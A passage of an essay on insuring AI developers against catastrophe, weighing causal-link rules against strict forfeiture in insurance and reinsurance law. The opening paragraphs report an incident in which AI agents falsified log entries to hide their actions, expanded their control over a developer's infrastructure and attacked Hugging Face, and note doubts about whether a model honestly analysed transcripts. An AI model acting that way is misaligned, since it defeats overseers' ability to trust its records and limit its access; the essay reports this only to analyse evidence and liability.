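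Some of the records were also unreliable. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified entries so that the log showed one action while the agent carried out another. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Agents had also gained control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure by July 19, the day before the company copied the message board, though the investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not be sure that it had analysed the transcripts honestly.

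Even perfect logs would not solve the problem of several safeguards failing together. Suppose a monitoring tool fails to raise an alarm that the person on duty would have ignored anyway. Repairing only the tool or replacing only the person would not have prevented the loss. A court that asks whether each failure made a difference on its own would therefore reach the absurd conclusion that neither did. *Puckett* partly avoids this by letting the insurer rely on a breach that is one of several causes, but the insurer must still show that the breach contributed to the loss.

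A clause like Hamilton's would be even harder to apply, because the incident may have had no single root cause. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to act as their developers intend) as of security. Cottage's clause would apply too easily, because almost any lapse in OpenAI's research environment was in some way involved.

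Investigators can test whether a missing safeguard mattered by rerunning the events with it in place. Suppose they repeat an evaluation, and agents launch an attack in 30 of 100 runs without the safeguard and 10 of 100 runs with it. The lapse tripled the risk, which satisfies an increased-risk test. For a contribution test, one can reason that 10 of the 30 attacks would have happened anyway, so the chance that the lapse mattered in the actual attack is (30 − 10) / 30, or about 67%. If the counts were 15 and 10, the chance would be about 33%, and an insurer with the burden of proof would probably lose even though the lapse had raised the risk by half.

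These figures mean little unless the reruns resemble the original events. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. Wijk and colleagues could not question it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. This was a sensible safety measure, but it ruled out the most direct experiment. Even with the model, investigators would have to recreate tens of thousands of agents running at once on infrastructure that OpenAI has since changed. Models also respond differently from one run to the next, and agents that react to each other's messages can turn small differences into large ones.

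### Keeping the records and opening them

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major AI claim, and that governments make developers disclose severe incidents. Both would help, but a forensic report is only as good as the logs it relies on. A duty to retain logs would have to cover the alerts and the staff's responses as well as the agents' actions, and should include exact times. Wijk and colleagues received only approximate start and end times for each transcript and had to reconstruct the rest, using 20 exact timestamps to check their method. The developer would also need to keep a copy of the model and store at least one set of logs where neither its staff nor its agents could change them.

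An independent investigator with legal powers would not need a developer's invitation. Wijk and colleagues admitted that worry about discouraging other developers from letting outsiders in had affected their judgement in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that OpenAI should offer the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes. The commenter added that if companies refuse, legislators should consider compelling them after sufficiently severe incidents.

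The comparison is a good one, but American law complicates it for insurance by keeping the NTSB's own accident reports out of civil suits for damages. Litigants can still use its investigators' factual reports. If an AI investigator's conclusions decided who received billions of dollars, witnesses would bring lawyers and might be less candid about what went wrong. A scheme could make the same division, letting insurers and courts use the factual findings but keeping the investigator's opinion on the probable cause out of the claim.

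Neither reform helps if the developer has already destroyed the records. An English court faced a simple version of this problem in *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. Since the goldsmith would not produce them, the court told the jury to presume that they were of the finest quality that would fit the setting. Modern rules are often more cautious. American federal courts can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, but the defendant can rebut the presumption.

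Under a similar rule for AI, a court could presume that a developer's breach contributed to a catastrophe if the developer had destroyed or withheld the relevant logs. The presumption should cover only what the missing logs could have shown. If a developer hides its training logs, a court has good reason to suspect a problem with the training, but little reason to conclude that an overdue fire inspection caused a cyberattack. The rule would also have to deal with AI agents that delete logs without the developer intending it, although the developer decided what those agents could access.

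### When the presumption reaches the victims

Such a presumption makes it easier for victims to hold the developer liable, but it also helps the insurer in a dispute over cover, because the insurer can refuse to pay if a breach contributed to the loss.

In the earlier example, a developer owes victims $20 billion and has a state indemnity for everything above $500 million. Suppose the developer destroys its logs after the catastrophe. The presumption helps the victims win their lawsuit, but the state then uses the same presumption to withhold $19.5 billion. The victims, who never had the logs and could not have protected them, are left with a judgment the developer cannot pay.

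Section 11(3) would produce much the same result without any special presumption, because it already puts the burden on the policyholder. A developer without logs would struggle to show that its breach could not have increased the risk, and having lost the logs innocently would not make this easier.

Following Columbia's handling of the Cottage claim, the state could separate the two disputes by paying the victims first and then trying to recover the money from the developer. The presumption would apply only at the second stage. A developer that had destroyed its records would bear the consequences, up to the limit of its assets. But Columbia was trying to recover about $5 million from a group of hospitals, and a state seeking $19.5 billion from a bankrupt AI company would probably never recover most of it.

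## What the rule does to safety incentives and premiums

A bankrupt developer can repay little, so the threat of losing cover is useful mainly for making developers take precautions before a loss occurs. Strict forfeiture looks like a stronger threat than a contribution test, because every breach puts the cover at risk, whether or not it contributed to the loss. Simple arithmetic shows how much stronger it is and who pays for the difference.

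### A developer that can pay its debts

Suppose a developer is insured against liability for a catastrophe that would cause harm worth L. The chance of the catastrophe in a given year is p₀ if the developer complies with a safety condition and rises to p₁ if it breaches the condition. The policy covers all of L, and the developer has already paid the premium, so it can lose only its cover by breaching. Assume that after a catastrophe the insurer always discovers a breach, that courts judge causation correctly, and that the developer cares only about its average costs. Assume for now that its assets, A, exceed L.

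Under strict forfeiture, a developer in breach pays the loss L whenever the catastrophe happens, so the breach costs it p₁ × L on average, where p₁ is the probability of catastrophe with the breach. Under a contribution test, the insurer still pays for catastrophes that would have happened anyway, which have probability p₀. The breach therefore costs the developer (p₁ − p₀) × L on average, which equals the harm the breach adds for everyone else. The developer will then comply whenever compliance costs less than the harm it prevents, which is what economists want from a liability rule.

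The real figures are unknown, but suppose p₀ is 1%, p₁ is 1.2% and L is $100 billion. The breach then adds $200 million a year in expected harm, which is also what it costs the developer under the contribution test. Under forfeiture it costs the developer $1.2 billion a year, so the developer would spend up to that much on a precaution worth $200 million.

Economists have studied the same problem in negligence law. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) describes an example from *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (Kahan, 1989), in which a stadium needs a ten-foot fence but the owner builds a nine-foot one. The owner should pay for damage by balls that cross between nine and ten feet up, but not for damage by higher balls, which a ten-foot fence would also have missed. Most economic models had wrongly made the owner pay for both. The error was easy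 to overlook because it did not change the models' predictions. An owner who knows that the law requires ten feet will build ten feet and owe nothing, so the size of the penalty for nine feet hardly matters.

An insurer can defend forfeiture in the same way. If a condition is clear and worth its cost, the developer will comply, so the excessive penalty does damage only when the condition costs more than it is worth or the developer cannot tell what it requires.

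Grady (1983), in *A New Positive Economic Theory of Negligence*, analysed what happens when the legal standard is unclear. Suppose a dam owner is unsure how high a court would want the walls to be. If walls an inch too low make him liable for every flood, he will build higher than he thinks necessary, because a small shortfall could ruin him. Grady calls this a "sword of Damocles" effect. If he is liable only for floods that proper walls would have stopped, being an inch short costs him very little, but building too high wastes the whole cost of the extra wall, since an owner with proper walls isn't liable for floods that still get over them. He will therefore tend to build slightly too low.

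A developer that has promised to keep "industry-standard safeguards" is in the dam owner's position. Forfeiture would lead it to do more than the promise requires, and a contribution test would probably lead it to do slightly less. Where the harm is catastrophic, too much care may be better than too little. But Hylton (2015), in *Causation and Care in Tort Law*, found that negligence law with a causation requirement can produce too much care or too little, depending on the probabilities of the events between the carelessness and the harm. Grady's result may therefore not hold for every kind of risk.

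### A developer that cannot pay

A catastrophe could easily cost more than a developer owns. If a developer with $20 billion in assets and no cover is liable for a $100 billion loss, it pays $20 billion and victims go without the other $80 billion. The table below gives the average yearly cost of a breach to the developer and the average yearly uncompensated loss at three levels of assets. In every row, the breach adds $200 million of expected harm.

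| Developer's assets | Cost of a breach under forfeiture | Cost of a breach under a contribution test | Unpaid loss under forfeiture | Unpaid loss under a contribution test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $60 million | $10 million | $1,140 million | $190 million |
| $20 billion | $240 million | $40 million | $960 million | $160 million |
| $100 billion | $1,200 million | $200 million | None | None |

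The contribution test is much too weak for a developer with $20 billion, which would skip a precaution that costs $50 million and prevents $200 million of harm. Forfeiture comes close to the right figure, but only because its excessive penalty happens to offset the developer's lack of money. A developer with $5 billion would take too little care under either rule.

If the developer breaches the condition, victims lose six times as much under forfeiture as under the contribution test, but forfeiture also makes a breach less likely. If compliance costs $100 million, for example, the developer complies under forfeiture and the insurance covers victims in full. Under the contribution test, the developer breaches and victims face an average unpaid loss of $160 million. Forfeiture is worse for victims only when the developer breaches anyway, either because compliance costs more than $240 million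 or by mistake. Forfeiture would reduce victims' overall unpaid loss only if it prevented more than five in six of the breaches that would happen under the contribution test. That would be hard to achieve because so many breaches are oversights. A larger penalty can make a company check its compliance more often, but some oversights will still happen.

Forfeiture also deters badly once a developer has broken any condition, and a developer with dozens of conditions to meet may often be in breach of one. Suppose the developer lets its office fire certificate lapse, which has no effect on the chance of the catastrophe. It loses its cover and now bears a 1% risk of a $20 billion loss, an average cost of $200 million. If it then skips a safety test, raising the risk to 1.2%, its average cost rises by only another $40 million, the same weak deterrent as under the contribution test.

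If the insurer discovered only half of all breaches, every cost and unpaid loss in the table would halve. The model works only if the law makes developers buy cover or the state subsidises it, because a developer with $20 billion would not buy full cover voluntarily. A fair premium would be at least $1 billion a year, but without insurance the developer would lose only $200 million a year on average, because it cannot lose more than it has.

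### Relevant conditions under English law

Under the English increased-risk test, the insurer cannot refuse the claim because of the lapsed fire certificate, since the lapse could not have increased the risk of the catastrophe. The skipped safety test could have increased that risk, so the insurer can refuse every claim for a catastrophe of that kind. Of every twelve catastrophes that follow such a breach, ten would have happened anyway. An accurate contribution test would make the insurer pay for those ten, but English law would not. The developer faces the same $240 million cost as under forfeiture, and the victims bear the same $960 million of unpaid loss.

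The Law Commission's *Insurance Contract Law*, a summary of the 2014 recommendations, explains that breaching a term about a particular type of loss should suspend the insurer's liability for that type of loss. The Law Commissions intended the suspension to include losses of that type that the breach did not affect.

Grady's analysis also applies here, because the rule that makes his dam owner build too high covers only harm of a kind that more precaution would have reduced. That is close to the English test, and under both, a small increase in risk can bring a disproportionate cost. For example, a breach that raises the risk from 1% to 1.001% adds $1 million of expected harm but costs the developer slightly over $200 million.

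Even so, for a developer that cannot pay its debts, the English test creates better incentives than forfeiture does. The developer doesn't waste money preventing harmless lapses just to protect its cover, and a harmless lapse doesn't weaken its reason to avoid dangerous lapses. But a relevant breach leaves victims as badly off as they would be under forfeiture.

### When nobody can tell whether the breach mattered

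The contribution test does well in the model partly because the model's courts never make mistakes. A real court that had only the example's statistics would think it about 17% likely that the breach had caused the catastrophe. An insurer with the burden of proof would therefore lose every time, and the breach would cost the developer nothing. Moving the burden of proof to the developer would not help, because the developer could point to the 83% chance that the breach made no difference.

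Ben-Shahar reports that legal scholars call this "recurring misses". The usual example is a manufacturer that causes 40% of injuries of a certain kind and never pays for any of them. The opposite error is also possible. If a breach more than doubled the risk, the insurer would win every time on the statistics alone, and the contribution test would work just like forfeiture. If evidence about the particular event survives, it can reduce both errors.

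One solution is to divide the loss according to the probability that the breach caused it. In the example, the insurer would pay five-sixths of the $100 billion and the developer would pay the remaining $16.7 billion, which it can afford. The breach would then cost the developer $200 million a year on average, exactly the harm it adds, and victims would receive everything they are owed. No other rule in the example achieves both. According to Ben-Shahar, the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that dividing liability this way gives injurers the right incentives in general.

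There are strong objections to dividing the loss this way. Someone would have to estimate how much the breach raised the risk, and for a type of catastrophe that has never happened, that would be little better than a guess. Dividing the loss can also increase a court's average error. Ben-Shahar gives the example of a $100 harm that a defendant has a 40% chance of having caused. A court that refuses to hold the defendant liable is wrong by $40 on average. If it makes the defendant pay $40, it is wrong by $48 on average, because it charges a defendant who caused the harm $60 too little and one who didn't $40 too much. However, this comparison counts only errors after the event, not the effect on safety.

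A large deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears, avoids the question of causation. If the developer had to bear the first $20 billion of any catastrophe, a breach would cost it an extra $40 million a year on average, the same as under a perfectly accurate contribution test. The insurer would always pay the other $80 billion. But a catastrophe would ruin even a developer that had done nothing wrong.

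### What a harmless lapse can reveal

So far the model includes only the effect of each breach on the risk. Insurers can fairly object that a breach, such as leaving a yacht's extinguisher tags out of date, is also evidence of general carelessness.

The economist Bengt Holmström formalised this idea in 1979 by studying contracts in which one party depends on another's effort but cannot observe it directly. Under his informativeness principle, the best contract takes account of any signal that adds information about that effort, even if the signal had no effect on the outcome. An insurer could therefore have good reason to penalise a lapse that did not cause the loss.

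Expired tags can be strong evidence that a yacht owner is careless, even after a grounding. For example, suppose 20 out of 100 owners are careless, and half of the careless owners and 5% of the careful ones have expired tags. Ten careless owners and four careful ones then have expired tags, so an owner with expired tags has a 71% chance of being careless, compared with 20% for owners in general.

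But Holmström's principle does not imply that an owner should lose the whole claim over a breach. In the example, the four careful owners would lose their claims along with the ten careless ones. A smaller penalty, such as a higher deductible, would also use the breach as evidence of carelessness, but do less harm when that inference is wrong.

The timing of the insurer's checks also matters. Expired tags are just as informative in a year without an accident, so an insurer that wanted to encourage care would look for them during the policy period and then charge more or insist on repairs. Under strict forfeiture, it can collect the premium all year and look for expired tags only after a claim, when finding them lets it refuse to pay.

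The principle also requires the signal to add to what the insurer already knows. If the yacht has sunk with its records, an old survey showing expired tags may be some of the best evidence available. After an AI catastrophe, investigators may spend months studying how the developer trained and monitored its models, and a lapsed fire certificate would add almost nothing to what they learn.

Finally, Holmström's model has only two parties, and the penalty falls on the one whose effort is in doubt, whereas with liability insurance much of it falls on victims.

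### Drivers under 25 and the cost of disputes

Insurers also use some policy terms to sort customers into groups. One example is the exclusion for drivers under 25, which New Zealand's rule made hard to enforce. Suppose a crash costs $10,000, and the chance of crashing each year is 3% for drivers under 25 and 2% for older drivers. The insurer charges $200 for a policy limited to older drivers, but a 20-year-old drives under it anyway.

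The insurer would not lose money here if the contribution test were accurate. One in three of the young driver's crashes would be due to her age, and the insurer would pay for the other two, at an average cost of $200, which is what it charged. But a court can rarely tell which crashes are due to her age. Her age is never the more likely explanation, so the insurer pays for all her crashes, at an average cost of $300, and has to charge older drivers more.

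The insurers' argument is therefore about the difficulty of proof. It is a good argument for terms based on facts like age, so New Zealand's new exemptions for those terms seem sensible. Safety conditions are different because the policyholder can choose whether to comply with them, and because it is often easier to investigate whether a breach caused the loss.

Insurers can also argue that causation is expensive to dispute, whereas it is easy to check whether a tag has expired. This expense matters for small claims. In the Texas helicopter case, the lawyers cost more than four times as much as the helicopter. It matters much less for a catastrophe. If every $100 billion loss led to a $200 million dispute about causation, a 1.2% yearly risk of such a loss would make the average cost $2.4 million a year, which is small compared with the other figures in the model. Delay would probably hurt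 victims more than legal fees would.

Strict forfeiture also does not prevent litigation. The yacht owner and its insurer spent about five years in dispute, mostly about which law applied, even though the rule was supposed to be simple.

### Effects on premiums

Requiring a causal link would raise premiums because insurers would have to pay more claims. In the model, an insurer applying an accurate contribution test pays an average of $1 billion a year per developer, whether or not the developer complies, because it pays only for catastrophes that would have happened even with compliance. Under forfeiture, it pays nothing to a developer in breach, so if one developer in ten is in breach, the average cost per policy is $900 million. Replacing forfeiture with the contribution test would then raise a competitive premium by about 11%, before any change in behaviour. In return, developers would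 no longer lose cover because of a breach that did not contribute to the loss.

The actual increase for ordinary insurance is probably much smaller, because the Law Commissions accepted that insurers very rarely relied on technical breaches. If insurers had refused one claim in 200 for this reason, and the average refused claim was of ordinary size, paying those claims would raise premiums by about 0.5%.

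The British government forecast that its reforms would benefit businesses by £8.8 million a year after costs. RPC's *Insurance contract law* (2014), an opinion from the official committee that reviews such estimates, approved the forecast. The expected gains included £5.4 million from fewer disputes, £1.9 million from less time spent preparing to buy insurance, and £5.3 million from insurers' stronger rights against fraudulent claims. The government also expected extra costs from appeals on new points of law. Intelligent Insurer's *UK updates 100 year-old insurance rules* quotes the government's public claim that businesses would gain around £100 million over ten years.

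These figures are of little use for assessing section 11, because they combine several reforms and may not cover section 11 at all. The committee's opinion contains no estimate of the effect on premiums. The Scottish Law Commission recorded that the bill introduced in July 2014 left out the clause on terms relevant to particular losses, which became section 11, because the government thought it too controversial to include. The committee published its opinion that September, before Parliament added the clause.

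In an earlier assessment, from 2012, the Scottish Law Commission expected the reforms to bring "higher premiums and more certain claims payments", but it attributed this to better disclosure by policyholders and to proportionate remedies for breaching the duty to disclose. It treated the extra claims payments as neutral overall, because policyholders would pay for them through their premiums. The same reasoning applies to a causal-link rule if the policyholder suffers the loss. In liability insurance, more certain payment also benefits victims, who pay none of the premium.

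All of these were forecasts, and no study seems to have measured what section 11 did to premiums or litigation after it took effect in 2016. New Zealand has had its rule since the 1970s, but the evidence there is also thin. The *Impact Statement* that its business ministry, MBIE, prepared for the country's recent reforms described the evidence on unfair insurance terms as largely anecdotal, and unfair terms are a different problem from irrelevant breaches. According to *The Law of Insurance Warranties*, a legal textbook, practitioners in New Zealand and Australia have accepted their countries' rules despite the criticism and think they cope reasonably well. This suggests that causal-link rules do not ruin insurance markets, but they may still cost insurers money. New Zealand's decision to exempt certain terms suggests that applying the rule to some of them did.

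### Do insurers make their customers safer?

The case for strict conditions also assumes that insurers choose them well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the long debate about this. Insurance makes people less careful because someone else will pay for their losses, so it improves safety overall only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk more than make up for that.

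Trout cites insurers that have enforced private safety codes, audited companies, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter regulation. He also cites insurers that have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with each other, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information. He concludes that insurers sometimes improve safety and that the dispute is about how often and under what conditions, but his examples cannot establish how often they do.

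Trout's own theory is that insurers can do the most good with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers. A company with unsafe products tends to lose business, so it already has some reason to be careful. It has less reason to prevent a rare disaster that it could not pay for and may not take seriously. Trout finds several such problems among frontier developers, including competitive pressure, overconfident founders and the prospect of a government rescue. He thinks insurers could help if the law required catastrophe cover, ideally from a single specialised mutual, which would be owned by its policyholders. He does not expect this to happen without government intervention. Trout works for an AI insurance firm, which he says did not fund the research.

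Refusing claims is one of several tools he lists, along with deductibles, monitoring and premiums that reflect each customer's risk. The historical successes that Trout and colleagues describe relied on other methods, not on denying cover for breaches unrelated to the loss. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and it became known for testing products. The Closed Claims Project pooled data from medical malpractice claims and turned them into best practices, which Trout and colleagues credit with helping to reduce deaths sharply.

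There is nevertheless a reasonable argument for making AI insurance depend on continuing good practice. Trout and colleagues recommend regular evaluations during the policy, and suggest that reinsurers might encourage insurers to require certain minimum standards for obtaining cover. They also report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, so a check at the start could soon be out of date. An insurer could pay claims only if the developer had kept up with best practice throughout the year, which would give the developer a reason to keep improving its safeguards after obtaining cover.

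"Best practice" is vague and broad. A developer could not be sure what the standard required in a given month, so it would face the dam owner's problem. It might spend heavily on whatever an auditor could easily check and avoid writing down its doubts about the rest. Because best practice covers almost every aspect of safety, an English court that looked at the whole term, as in *MOK*, would let nearly any shortfall defeat the claim. The increased-risk test would then protect the developer no better than strict forfeiture.

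An insurer could avoid this by writing separate conditions for separate dangers and updating them during the year on a fixed schedule. For example, one condition could require tests of whether each new model can help make biological weapons, and another could require limits on the model's internet access. If the developer missed a biological test and its agents then attacked a hospital's computers, the insurer would have to pay, unless missing the test could also have made the cyberattack more likely.

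## How a breach passes from developer to insurer to state

An insurer that has to pay for the attack on the hospital, despite the missed biological test, will want its reinsurer to reimburse it. But the reinsurance is a separate contract and may treat the missed test differently. If the reinsurer is the state, a rule that protects the developer could leave the insurer with a loss it had expected the public to cover.

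### Who has promised what

Victims usually have no contract with the developer. The developer owes them damages under the law of negligence or product liability, whatever its insurance policy requires. It makes its safety promises to the private insurer. If it misses a required test, it breaks its promise to the insurer, which may then refuse to pay, and victims suffer as a result.

The insurer in turn makes promises to the state. Some may repeat the developer's conditions, so the insurer can lose its reinsurance because of the developer's lapse. Others may concern the insurer's own conduct, such as auditing every developer once a year. If the insurer skips an audit, the state may refuse to reimburse it even though the developer kept all its promises, and the insurer still owes the developer the full claim.

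Suppose a developer causes $20 billion of harm and has $5 billion of its own. Because state reinsurance is available, an insurer has sold the developer a $15 billion policy. The state has agreed to reimburse whatever the insurer pays above $500 million, and the insurer could raise $3 billion without help. Both contracts require the developer to keep a current fire certificate for its offices. The certificate lapses, but this has no bearing on the catastrophe. The following table shows who pays, depending on which contracts have a causal-link rule. A contract without one has strict forfeiture.

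| Where the causal-link rule applies | Developer pays | Insurer pays | State pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both contracts | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $14.5 billion | Nothing |
| Only the insurance | $5 billion | $3 billion, then fails | Nothing | $12 billion |
| Only the reinsurance | $5 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $15 billion |
| Neither contract | $5 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $15 billion |

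If both contracts include the rule, victims receive everything they are owed. The state would have to advance its share, though, because the insurer could not pay $15 billion up front and wait for reimbursement.

When only the insurance has the causal-link rule, the insurer owes $15 billion and can recover none of it from the state. It pays what it can and becomes insolvent, which may also leave its other policyholders without cover. A sensible insurer that understood these terms would copy the state's strict condition into the developer's policy if the law allowed, and otherwise refuse to sell. A strict condition in the reinsurance therefore tends to end up in the insurance too.

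A causal-link rule does not help victims if it appears only in the reinsurance. The state would overlook the breach, but the insurer can still refuse the claim, leaving the state no payment to reimburse. The insurer might want to pay anyway to keep a valuable customer. But the state would have good reason to reimburse only what the insurer was obliged to pay, since otherwise the insurer could give away $14.5 billion of public money by spending $500 million of its own.

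### The unwatched fish farm

In the leading case on such a mismatch, Vesta, a Norwegian insurer, covered a fish farm whose owner had warranted that somebody would watch it 24 hours a day. Nobody watched it at night, and a storm damaged the farm. Norwegian law governed the insurance and made a breach of warranty relevant only if it had caused the loss, so Vesta had to pay. Underwriters at Lloyd's had reinsured 90% of the risk under a contract governed by English law, which still had strict forfeiture. They refused to pay Vesta, citing the missing night watch.

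The two contracts had nearly the same wording because London brokers had drafted both. According to the journal article *Reinsurance, Brokers and the Conflict of Laws*, the brokers thought insuring fish farms could be lucrative and apparently wanted a standard package to sell worldwide. The farm's owner had objected to the watch warranty, and Vesta had told the brokers so, but the warranty stayed in.

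The dispute ended when the reinsurers lost in the House of Lords in *Forsikringsaktieselskapet Vesta v. J. N. E. Butcher* (1989). As vLex's *House Of Lords Reverses The Court Of Appeal In Wasa V. Lexington* explains, English rather than Norwegian law governed the reinsurance, and the judges had to decide what the parties had meant by it. The parties had intended the two contracts to be "back to back", so that the reinsurance would cover the same losses as the insurance. The watch warranty in the reinsurance therefore had to have the same effect as the identical warranty in the Norwegian policy. Lord Lowry said that the parties could have looked up that effect in a foreign "legal dictionary".

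This was a sensible reading of the bargain. Vesta had kept only 10% of the risk, and could hardly have meant to keep all of it whenever Norwegian law required it to pay despite a breach. But the judges had to stretch the words a good deal to hold the reinsurers liable, because both contracts expressly said that failure to comply with any warranty would make the policy "null and void".

The Court of Appeal went a little further in *Groupama v Catatumbo* (2000). A Venezuelan insurer had covered ships on condition that they kept their classification, and London reinsurers had repeated the condition without seeing the original policy. Under Venezuelan law, as under Norwegian law, a breach did not affect cover unless it had caused the loss. The court gave the condition the same limited effect in the English reinsurance.

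### Where the alignment stops

The House of Lords' decision in *Lexington Insurance Co v AGF Insurance Ltd* (2009) showed the limits of this reasoning. Lexington, a Massachusetts insurer, had covered the aluminium company Alcoa's property from July 1977 to July 1980. Two London reinsurers took a small share of the risk for the same three years. Alcoa's sites were polluted between 1942 and 1986. The Supreme Court of Washington State, applying Pennsylvania law, held Lexington liable for the cost of cleaning them up, including damage done before its policy began. Lexington settled for about $103 million and asked the reinsurers for their share.

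The House of Lords unanimously decided that the reinsurers had covered only damage that occurred during the three years of their cover. Lord Mance, who gave one of the two main opinions, distinguished the fish farm case because Vesta's reinsurers could have found out in advance which country's law would govern the insurance. Nobody in 1977 could have predicted that Pennsylvania law would apply. The trial judge in Washington chose it years later because Pennsylvania was the only thing that the sites and insurers in a huge lawsuit all had in common.

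Lord Mance also thought that courts could adjust the effect of a warranty more easily than the period of cover. English law on warranties had long seemed too harsh, so he saw little harm in giving a foreign insurer the benefit of a milder rule. The period of cover is more basic because the reinsurer uses it to set its price. The principle that the two contracts should align helps courts work out what the parties meant, and he refused to turn it into "an inflexible rule of law".

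He also writes that, unless the reinsurance provides otherwise, the insurer must prove that it was liable under the insurance and that the reinsurance covers the loss. Many contracts make liability easier to prove with a "follow the settlements" clause, which obliges the reinsurer to accept the insurer's settlement of a claim if the insurer acted honestly and in a businesslike way. Such a clause does not extend the reinsurance to losses outside its terms. If the state's contract clearly excluded any loss suffered while a developer was in breach, the exclusion would still apply after an honest settlement by the insurer.

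The fish farm and Venezuelan cases involved proportional reinsurance, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed share of the losses under a particular policy. It is natural to assume that a reinsurer who takes 90% of a policy also accepts its terms. Under most of the AI proposals, the state would pay only above a high threshold, and it would probably reinsure many insurers under its own standard terms. That makes it much harder to infer that the government meant to adopt whatever conditions each insurer had agreed with each developer, under whichever law governed their contract.

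### Section 11 in a reinsurance contract

Since 2016, English law has narrowed the gap that Vesta faced. The government's *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) confirm that the Act covers reinsurance and retrocession, which is reinsurance that a reinsurer buys for itself. An insurer that buys reinsurance counts as the "insured", so it can rely on section 11 against its reinsurer.

That might still not have been enough for Vesta. Norwegian law let an insurer refuse to pay only if the missing watch actually caused the loss, whereas section 11 protects the insured only if the breach could not have increased the risk of that loss. A watchman might have tightened the moorings or called for help as the storm rose. Vesta could therefore have had to pay the fish farm because the missing watch did not cause the damage, but failed to recover under section 11 because a watch could have reduced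 the risk. It would still have needed the House of Lords' reasoning under the reformed law.

The same thing could happen to an AI insurer whose two contracts both have a causal-link rule. Suppose Nebraska's contribution test governs the developer's policy and section 11 governs the reinsurance. After a catastrophe, the evidence on whether a missed safety test contributed to the loss is evenly balanced. The insurer has to pay the developer's claim because it cannot prove that the breach contributed. It then has to prove to the reinsurer that the breach could not have increased the risk, and it fails on the same evidence. The insurer bears the whole loss although neither contract has strict forfeiture. To prevent this, both contracts need to use the same test and put the burden of proof on the party denying cover. The reinsurer would then have to prove against the insurer whatever the insurer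 failed to prove against the developer.

Section 11 may matter less in practice for *treaties*, the most common kind of reinsurance, in which a reinsurer covers a whole portfolio of policies in advance instead of assessing each one. The law firm CMS observes in *Insurance Act 2015: what does it mean for reinsurance?* that warranties are uncommon in treaties. A private reinsurer of hundreds of ordinary businesses has little use for a promise about one customer's sprinklers, but a state that reinsured a handful of frontier developers might well want promises about each of them.

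### Contracting out

Insurers and reinsurers can also agree to restore strict forfeiture. Section 16(2) of the *Insurance Act 2015* lets the parties to a business insurance contract agree to most terms that leave the insured worse off than the Act would. The main exception is the "basis of the contract" clause, which the Act bans. The Act also prevents contracting out at a consumer's expense, but neither a frontier developer nor its insurer counts as a consumer.

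Section 17 requires the insurer to take sufficient steps to draw such a "disadvantageous term" to the insured's attention before they make the contract, and requires the term to be "clear and unambiguous as to its effect". What is sufficient depends partly on the kind of insured, so a reinsurer would need to explain less to a large insurer than an insurer would to a small shop. An insured that actually knew about the term cannot object that the insurer failed to point it out, and its broker's knowledge counts as its own.

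In a guide for the insurance market, the London barristers' chambers 7KBW (2017) warn that writing that a section of the Act does not apply may not be enough to meet the requirement of clarity, because it does not explain the effect to the insured. Their model clause for excluding section 11 therefore also states that the insurer may rely on a breach even when it had no possible bearing on the loss. They admit that such drafting may become "somewhat laboured".

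In the High Court's *MOK Petro Energy FZC v Argo (No 604) Limited & Ors* (2024), the case about the uncertified pipelines, the policy provided that breach of a warranty "will, in normal circumstances, void this insurance policy." This wording failed to contract out of the Act. The words "in normal circumstances" leave the policyholder to guess when a breach would void the policy, and the policyholder cannot tell from the sentence that a breach irrelevant to the loss could defeat its claim.

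Section 17 protects an insured from being surprised by a term, but not one that understands the term and has to accept it anyway. If the state were the only reinsurer willing to cover AI catastrophes, insurers would have to accept its strict terms or leave the market. An insurer that accepted them would probably then use section 17 to put the same terms in the developer's policy. The two contracts would then match, and victims would go without $15 billion, as in the bottom row of the table.

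The fish farm decision would probably not help an insurer that had accepted a clause like 7KBW's. The judges in 1989 could read "null and void" in the light of Norwegian law because the parties had apparently not thought about the mismatch, whereas a reinsurer that spells out what happens after an irrelevant breach has. The reinsurer would be safer adding that the clause applies even if the insurer has to pay under the original policy.

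### Reseeded wheat and the public treasury

The United States has no general federal counterpart to section 11, so the default under a federal reinsurance scheme would depend heavily on how courts treat claims on public money. The starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947).

In March 1945 the Merrills, farmers in Bonneville County, Idaho, applied to a government-owned corporation to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the county committee, which acted as the corporation's agent, that they were planting 400 of those acres on land already sown with winter wheat. The committee assured them that the whole crop was insurable, but regulations the corporation had published in February excluded spring wheat reseeded on such land. Drought destroyed most of the crop in July, and the corporation refused to pay. An Idaho jury awarded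 the farmers their loss on all 460 acres, and the state's supreme court upheld the award because a private insurer would have been bound by what its agent knew.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed they were covered and assumed that they could have recovered from a private company. But publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, gave everyone legal notice of the regulations, and the agent had no authority to change them. Frankfurter wrote that courts had a duty "to observe the conditions defined by Congress for charging the public treasury." The government had entered crop insurance because private companies thought it too risky, and Frankfurter thought this confirmed that rules binding private insurers did not automatically bind the government "unless Congress has so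 provided." People want public reinsurance for AI for the same reason the government entered crop insurance.

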